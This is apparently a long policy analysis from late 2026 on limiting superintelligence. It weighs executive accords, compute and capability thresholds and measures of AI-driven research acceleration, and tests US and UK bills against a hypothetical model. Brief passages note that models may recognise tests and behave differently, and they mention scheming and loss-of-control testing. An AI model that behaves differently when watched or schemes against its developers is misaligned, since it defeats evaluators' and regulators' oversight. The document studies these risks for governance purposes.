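On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. At each company, an internal team and outside auditors would each check that these controls worked, and an independent board committee would make sure the company fixed any problems.

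The accord binds only the companies that signed it, but it covers training as well as deployment, and so includes research that Executive Order 14409 does not. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism.

After another meeting with officials, reported on 4 December, the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They want the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. It is therefore too early to judge whether the accord has changed what happens in laboratories.

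Trump signed another order on the same day as the accord, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in communications and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If Congress used the term as the administration does in a ban on superintelligence, the ban would also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

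In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report. After its first meeting, Clayton said in an interview that the force had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force's charter reportedly proposes studying whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

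Existing law may have more immediate force than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. The commission's powers come from statutes that Congress passed long before frontier models existed.

### Speed, secrecy and reach

The strongest argument for executive action is speed. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the Commerce Department intervened ten days later. An ordinary federal rule would probably have taken at least seven months. That delay would matter a great deal if a model could already help criminals attack hospitals.

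In biology, however, the government has been much quicker to stop research than to decide what policy should follow. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years. After the 2025 suspension, the replacement policy took more than fourteen months, and agencies still had to write their guidance after that. Scientists with harmless projects also had to wait.

Guidance can also adapt to evidence, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did. Scientists could read those guidelines, test the fears behind them and argue for changes. They cannot do this with a classified threshold or an unpublished framework. Keeping some cyber tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker might learn which flaws to look for. But the administration could publish deadlines, rules for choosing trusted partners and a procedure for appeals without revealing the tests.

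The next president could abandon any of these arrangements, but policy can also reverse under the same president. In less than 17 months, Trump went from cancelling a duty to report training runs to taking a model off the market. Guidance can last when scientists largely accept it and politicians lose interest, as happened with the recombinant DNA guidelines. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, which has become a subject of fierce political argument, so its executive policies are more likely to change as often as those on gain-of-function research.

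The limited reach of executive guidance is a harder problem than its instability. Export controls and pressure over releases can keep a model from customers, but they do not stop a company from training it or using it to build the next one. In 1977 Cambridge dealt with a similar gap by making federal guidance binding on private laboratories in the city. State legislatures have begun to impose their own duties on AI developers, but the task force Trump created in December 2025 is meant to challenge such laws in court.

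## Whether a limit on AI research can be measured

A statute could reach laboratories that executive guidance doesn't cover, but a fixed limit needs something an inspector can count, as embryologists count days. For AI, legislators have mostly proposed measuring the computing used to make a model. A limit could also be based on what the finished model can do, or on how much AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

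### Counting operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

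6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is above a line at 10^25 and below one at 10^26. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is about this size, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25.

The formula overestimates computation if it counts parameters that the model doesn't use for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting only those in use gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed. The two results fall on opposite sides of 10^25, so a law has to define its limit as operations performed.

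Training compute is known in advance, and inspectors can also check it against a developer's hardware. Suppose a data centre runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips on one job, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The job would pass 10^25 operations in 18 days and reach 3.6 × 10^25 in 65. If the chips ran for all 65 days, a company that claimed to have stayed below 10^25 would have to explain how it used them for the other 47.

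AI chips are fairly easy to trace. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but it doesn't show the auditor the content of the work.

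Nobody has a complete list of models above either threshold, because many companies no longer publish the size of their models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them, had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Only a few had passed 10^26 by then, probably including xAI's Grok 3. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

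### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then the time before 10^25 operations can do what once took 10^26 is

t = ln 10 / ln r years

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Where a 10^26 line would have to stand after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
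| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Sixtyfold | About seven months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. On that range, a tenfold fall in compute could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The paper measured how well models predicted text, which is very different from how dangerous they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on many different tests and estimated a rate of roughly sixfold, again with wide uncertainty.

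The sixtyfold figure is much less certain. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the legal analysis of AI licensing discussed earlier, argued in a forum post in late 2025 that the rate might be this high for developers catching up to a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because followers can copy methods and train on the leader's output. But such estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers can tune their models for these, which makes cheap models look closer to the leaders than they are. The catch-up rate is still the relevant one for a law meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

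If the legislature kept lowering the line to match, it would have to regulate many more people. At the fastest of the three rates, sixteen H100 chips could reach the two-year line in about 50 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 cost of those chips at about $500,000. A regulator that had been watching five to ten companies would then need to watch any university department or small firm that could spend that much.

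A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise over time. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a duty to file safety reports, but it could not prevent developers from reaching a given capability, because the threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew.

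Capability can also grow through methods that add little to training compute, or that use compute a law might not count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The formula above leaves out the compute used to generate those attempts, and a statute would have to specify whether it counts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, links this method to faster progress since 2024. The length of task that models can complete had been growing about threefold a year and now grows about tenfold. The post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute, because developers can't keep multiplying that share.

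A limit on training also does not cover the extra computing power that a finished model, such as o1, can use on each question. Developers can give their own models far more computing power than ordinary customers can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford very loosely estimates the difference at ten thousandfold, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

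Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, can keep a capable model below a limit on training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger R1. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of tests. The small model's compute total would not normally include the compute used to train R1.

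Even within one company, a newer model can take less compute to train than an older one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was generally the stronger model. By that estimate, a compute limit set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

### Testing what a model can do

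A capability threshold avoids these problems because it applies to the abilities legislators fear. Evaluators can give a model a practice network to break into or a faulty program to repair, and compare its results with those of skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, summarizes such results as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A ban on models with a horizon above 40 hours would look almost as exact as a ban on culturing human embryos beyond 14 days.

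METR could not have enforced that ban in 2026. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. Understanding AI reported that METR therefore struggled to set an upper limit on its estimate of the model's abilities, and that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

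METR can write harder tasks as models improve, but these take longer to prepare. To establish that a task takes a person a month, at least one person, and preferably several, must spend a month on it. Understanding AI also raises a more basic objection, that test designers choose tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark, while much of people's work is neither.

Tests can prove that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable to, because somebody else may later succeed where the testers failed, with better tools or instructions. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use. Evaluators look for signs of this, but they cannot rule it out. A developer who wanted to stay legal would also have little reason to look hard for abilities that the law forbids.

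Timing is also a problem, because a system can be tested only after at least part of its training, and by then the developer may already have the forbidden system. The test itself can also do damage, as one did to Hugging Face in July. A regulator could require tests at intervals during training and make the developer stop when a score approached the limit, but that would work only if abilities grew gradually between tests.

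### Measuring automated AI research

People who fear recursive self-improvement would rather limit automated AI research itself. AI companies already publish figures on this. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models for the ratings. It also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

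Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies only that each researcher's output has at least doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not enough to measure its effect. In a randomised trial that METR (2025) ran early that year, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools they used are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude.

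Survey results also depend on whether respondents are asked about time saved or value gained. An engineer might use AI to make 20 charts in an hour. Making all 20 without AI would have taken her two days, but she would have made only the two she needed. She would therefore report a huge gain in time but a small gain in value, which is why METR (2026) asked about time and value separately in a survey published in May.

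The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers, test scores and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

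METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

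The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders who looked only at released models would also have seen less acceleration, because some of the strongest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released.

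Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. Readers cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it might show other companies how to go faster.

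A regulator could demand the redacted evidence by law, which would remove much of the secrecy. But METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the people at both organisations who had seen it were still unsure how to combine it.

### What counts as acceleration

Anthropic has already tried to write a limit of this kind for itself. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define "dramatic acceleration" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition this way. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

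In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold had been crossed by October. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

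People with access to the same data couldn't agree on whether the number was above or below two. That is tolerable in a company's own policy, where the threshold serves as an early warning. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the number was above the limit, and could not do that for a limit of two with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A statute would also have to specify what is accelerating: overall AI progress, software progress or research labour. Suppose computing power and software each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the total, so software progress must be three times as fast. Cotra estimates that it must be two to three times as fast. Labour has to grow by more than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic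 model she uses, where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find.

That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such self-reports have a poor record and Cotra's estimate relies on many assumptions. But if she is roughly right, a ban on AI that "doubles the speed of research" might apply at very different times, depending on whether a court measured the researchers' work, the software or the finished models. Vaguer wording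 would not help. The Sanders–Casar bill refers to "greatly" accelerating research, and Reason has noted that people could argue over whether METR's doubling qualifies.

Access is a bigger obstacle to checking than money. The METR assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so a regulator with about 25 staff could repeat it every quarter at ten companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems broadly like that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, but a company with more to hide probably would not.

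### Combining the measures

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for expert advice, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends deciding what a policy should achieve before choosing a measure, which might be compute for one purpose and the number of users for another. It describes compute as the most attractive measure of what goes into a model, but usually recommends combining it with other measures. It also recommends letting officials replace a measure that stops working, rather than only adjust the threshold.

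Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide what a developer must then do. Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. The two positions are compatible if crossing the threshold has mild consequences. A company that a filter catches by mistake has to fill in some forms and undergo some tests. Under a ban, the same mistake would stop harmless research, and the opposite mistake would let through the system that the ban was meant to prevent.

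Scher and colleagues accept the first of those drawbacks. Their draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training it today, although people could keep using existing models.

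To enforce these limits, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, a group with 16 hidden chips could reach 10^22 in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. This protection would weaken as methods improved, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit will become more capable, perhaps much more. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and research that makes the treaty harder to verify.

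That research ban is supposed to keep the compute limit, the treaty's most exact limit, from going out of date. But the ban has no numerical threshold and is the least exact limit in the treaty. Someone would have to judge whether a particular idea advances towards superintelligence, and a researcher can have the idea without using a monitored chip. In the United States, the ban would also be the part of the treaty most open to a free speech challenge.

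The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old, which would avoid the need to measure acceleration. The limit is a length of time, as in the embryo law, and an inspector could check compliance against records of which models the staff and their agents used. The law would need to define when a model's training ends, since developers keep adjusting models after release, and a small adjustment should not restart the nine-month period. The limit also would not keep any particular capability out of the laboratory, because a company could use a dangerous model for research nine months after its training ended.

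| Possible limit | How exact is it? | What does checking cost? | How fast does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in culture, for embryos | Exact | Little: dated records and inspections | Not noticeably since 1984 |
| Training compute | Exact once the law says which operations count | Moderate: chip records, electricity use and access to data centres | What takes 10^26 FLOP may take 10^25 within seven months to four years |
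| Capability tests | Exact as a score, but a low score may understate ability | High: experts must test each model and keep writing harder tasks | METR's tasks became too easy in 2026 |
| Acceleration of AI research | Poor: 1.1 to 2.9 for one company over one period | A small expert team, but with deep access to company secrets | The comparison with research before AI gets harder every year |
| Age of the model used for research | Exact once the law defines the end of training | Moderate: records of internal use | The number keeps its meaning, but the models it permits grow more capable |

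## Bills that would forbid superintelligence, tested on a present-day system

The American bill of September 2026 would ban systems with certain abilities and pause development above a set amount of training compute. The British bill of the same month defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the state, and would make some automated AI research a crime. An earlier American bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require government testing but would not forbid any research.

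Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and the model then leads a quarter of the company's AI research, with employees approving its work. That share is realistic, since Anthropic put Claude's at 26 per cent in September.

### The American ban

Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's definition of superintelligence changed before he and Casar introduced it on 23 September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easily modified to do so. Current models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks already. The press release at introduction, reproduced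 in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

The example model probably falls outside the later definition, but that depends on which humans it is compared with. It may know more law, medicine and chemistry than any ordinary adult and still be worse than a good specialist at most professional work. A prosecutor would therefore prefer to compare it with ordinary adults, while the company would prefer to compare it with specialists.

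The bill's list of precursors is a much bigger problem for the company. Reason quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. The first characteristic is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to hack into computers, deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

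A model that leads a quarter of a company's research almost certainly has the capacity to automate research. The clause concerns what the model can do rather than how the company uses it, so having employees approve its work makes no difference. The company could stop using the model for research and still break the law by keeping the weights. Its investors might break the law too, since the ban extends to funding.

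The pause would also apply to the example model. In the House bill, it generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the model's training used 50 times that many. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

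Ending the pause might not help this company, because the separate ban on precursors has no end date in the sponsors' account. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the company's best hope would be to remove the model's ability to do AI research. That would be hard without also making the model worse at ordinary programming and statistics. Licensing would therefore be open mainly to models that lack all six traits, and few of the most capable models would qualify.

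Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, means being forced to dissolve and give up their charters. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, though, an engineer may not know that a model can automate research until after training it.

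### The British draft

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote a draft of Alex Sobel's bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under section 3 of the draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not compare AI with human intelligence.

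Under this definition, a model that outperformed every living mathematician would be lawful if it posed no threat to the state, while a program whose only ability was disabling military communications might be a superintelligence. The example model probably isn't a superintelligence, but its makers could not be sure without knowing how well the government's computers would withstand it.

The draft then deals with three kinds of precursor.

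**Resources** are inputs such as computing power, which the draft measures as capacity rather than as a total for each model. The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers, who would have to record who uses their chips, how many they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. The company would need about 145 days to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations that train its model, using 100,000 H100 chips at the speed assumed in the previous section. A designated supplier would record that use, but no clause makes that number of operations unlawful.

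**Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do each one "independently", without meaningful human direction.

**Accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible, and automated AI research must be one of them.

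Under section 7, activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include any designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill. If the company trained its model to break into networks so that banks could find their weaknesses before criminals did, it would be deliberately improving a listed skill. Section 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, and the people responsible could face life in prison. This part of the draft also binds the Crown, so the prohibition would cover Britain's intelligence agencies.

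More often a skill improves as a side effect, as when a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking. The company then commits an offence only if it was reckless. A prosecutor would have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and that the company either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Section 8 presumes this risk once a listed skill has materially improved, but it does not presume that the company behaved unreasonably.

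An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful. The Home Secretary could set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, and publish the reasoning behind them. If the company ignored a relevant precaution, a court could treat that as enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Following the precautions would give the company substantial but not complete protection.

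### When human approval makes research lawful

The company's research is the hardest part of the example. Section 14 makes it a crime to pursue a listed accelerant intentionally, with penalties up to life. Automated AI research counts only if the aim is to have AI systems do a substantial part of it with "material autonomy". Section 6(3) gives two conditions for material autonomy, and both must hold:

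1. The system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

A model that leads a quarter of the research meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how staff approve its work. The research is probably lawful if the model proposes an experiment, an engineer approves the design, and the model gets permission before changing direction. If the engineer approves only a general goal and the model spends the week choosing its own methods, the research is probably unlawful.

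Much real research falls between these cases. Suppose an engineer asks the model to try 200 variations of a training method overnight and specifies how it should choose them. She has approved the method, so she has a good argument that the 200 runs are one stage. But if the model notices a better approach during the night and switches to it, the switch looks like a new design without prior approval. The draft does not define a "material stage", so a jury might have to decide whether the switch began one.

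The draft also does not specify how careful the human approval must be. For precursor skills, section 5(4) disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6(3) has no similar words. If the company's model reached 400 decision points a day and ten engineers shared them, each engineer would have 12 minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. As the model got faster, they might approve everything it proposed. A judge could interpret the Act according to its purpose, as the House of Lords did with cloned embryos, and hold that such approval does not count. But a defendant facing a life sentence would have a strong argument for the literal reading.

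A company might commit the offence by building a fully automated researcher, even while its staff still approved every stage, because the offence concerns the objective of *enabling* autonomous research.

Under the draft, the company's own employees give the approval that matters. The draft creates no licence for the company to apply for and no independent regulator like the HFEA. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for it. Inspectors could test the company's model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could also order work to stop for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken the law, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. The draft provides no appeal against these orders, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review.

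Ministers could add further skills or accelerants by regulations that both Houses approve, and resources by regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. The core definition of superintelligence, the only part without a number, would stay in primary legislation. The draft also has some clear errors. For example, section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Parliament could easily correct that, but deciding what counts as a material stage would take more thought.

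### Testing without a ban

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to CongressDocket, the Energy Secretary can propose another definition, but Congress has to approve it. This threshold is therefore harder to change than the one in the House ban, which an official would adjust every year. That keeps a regulator from loosening or tightening it alone, but Congress may be too slow to keep up with better training methods.

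The example model took five times the threshold, so its developer would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about the model's training and design before deploying it commercially. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is a heavy penalty for a start-up, but some frontier developers could afford the minimum.

The department would have 90 days to set up its testing programme. The tests would look for problems such as loss of control and scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The bill defines superintelligence and raises nationalisation as a possible response, but it does not forbid building it. The prohibition covers commercial deployment, so the company could probably keep using the model to design its successor while the government tested it.

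| What the company does | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Unlawful during the pause; probably unlawful afterwards because of the precursor ban | Lawful unless it aims to improve a listed skill or acts recklessly | Lawful, with duties to the Energy Department |
| Uses it for research, with approval at every stage | Unlawful | Probably lawful, unless the aim is to remove the need for approval | Probably lawful |
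| Uses it for research, with approval of the overall goal only | Unlawful | Probably a crime, with a sentence of up to life | Probably lawful |
| Stores the weights without using them | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Sells access to it | Unlawful | Lawful unless it can defeat the state's authorities | Lawful after complying with the testing programme |

### Would the American bill outlaw existing systems?

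The bill would probably forbid today's frontier models, and its sponsors partly intend it to. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that it would criminalise these models because of what later ones might do. He relies on the sponsors' press release, which describes existing models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", two abilities on the bill's list.

Casar has replied to a broader version of this charge that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. He also said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. These statements are consistent if the bill allows an AI system that reads X-rays and forbids one that does AI research, but companies increasingly sell one general model for both purposes.

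Some of the traits could cover much weaker systems. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, but nobody thinks it is a step towards superintelligence. A judge might exclude it by requiring that the deception "could lead to" superintelligence, but that phrase is vague. A better draft could require a trait to reach a stated level of ability and to appear in a general-purpose system. This would cover fewer weak systems, but the regulator would then need tests of ability, and METR has struggled to keep such tests difficult enough.

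### Are the definitions too vague?

Both bills define superintelligence partly by a catastrophe that nobody can safely reproduce in a test. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but not whether it could overthrow a government. In the United States, vague wording could also make a criminal ban unconstitutional.

One answer is to base a legal presumption on something measurable. *Article II* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build such a system, so nobody has to prove what the finished system could do. The British draft's weaker presumption depends on an expert's opinion that a skill has improved. A measurable trigger would be clearer to developers, but it would bring back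 the problem that training compute becomes a worse guide to danger each year.

Supporters could also reply that many criminal laws depend on judgement, as when juries decide whether a driver was dangerous or a doctor grossly negligent. That is a fair point, but juries can draw on a shared idea of careful driving and on doctors' evidence about ordinary medical practice. Developers do not yet agree on what counts as careful automated research. The British draft's precautions might help them agree, because the Home Secretary would have to explain how each precaution reduced a particular risk and review the reasoning at least every six months.

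### Would research move abroad?

Moving research abroad would be an easier way to avoid the British draft than the American bill. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company with offices and data centres in California. Section 38 applies the law if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in Britain, so a London team could not avoid it merely by running its experiments on computers abroad, but the law would no longer apply if the whole team moved.

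The record of American stem cell research suggests that fewer researchers move abroad than threaten to. It is only a rough guide to what AI researchers would do, because a stem cell scientist had to find a new job abroad, whereas Google could transfer a researcher within the company. A life sentence is also a much stronger reason to leave than losing a grant.

American companies would have fewer places to relocate, since they would need enormous data centres and chips that American firms design. Sanders and Casar want the government to use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence, and the government could use the same controls against a company that left. Countries with their own chips would be much harder to influence.

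### Would rivals gain?

Trump gave the simplest version of this objection at the United Nations General Assembly, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said. He added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. If he is right, that lead weakens the case against a short pause, because the United States could stop for a while without falling behind. It does much less to weaken the case against a permanent ban, because China could eventually overtake the United States.

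Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. This is persuasive if superintelligence would certainly escape control. But many people think it might or might not escape, and that whoever built a controllable system first could gain a decisive military advantage. Some also trust their own government to take more care than a rival would.

The effect of a ban in one country depends heavily on how rival countries respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States and China each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building an uncontrollable system in the next decade. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent. A perfectly effective American ban would reduce it to 10 per cent if China carried on as before. If China hurried to take advantage and its risk rose to 25 per cent, the overall risk would be higher than without the ban.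 If China slowed down because it no longer feared losing, the overall risk could fall below 10 per cent. Nobody has good evidence about which response is most likely.

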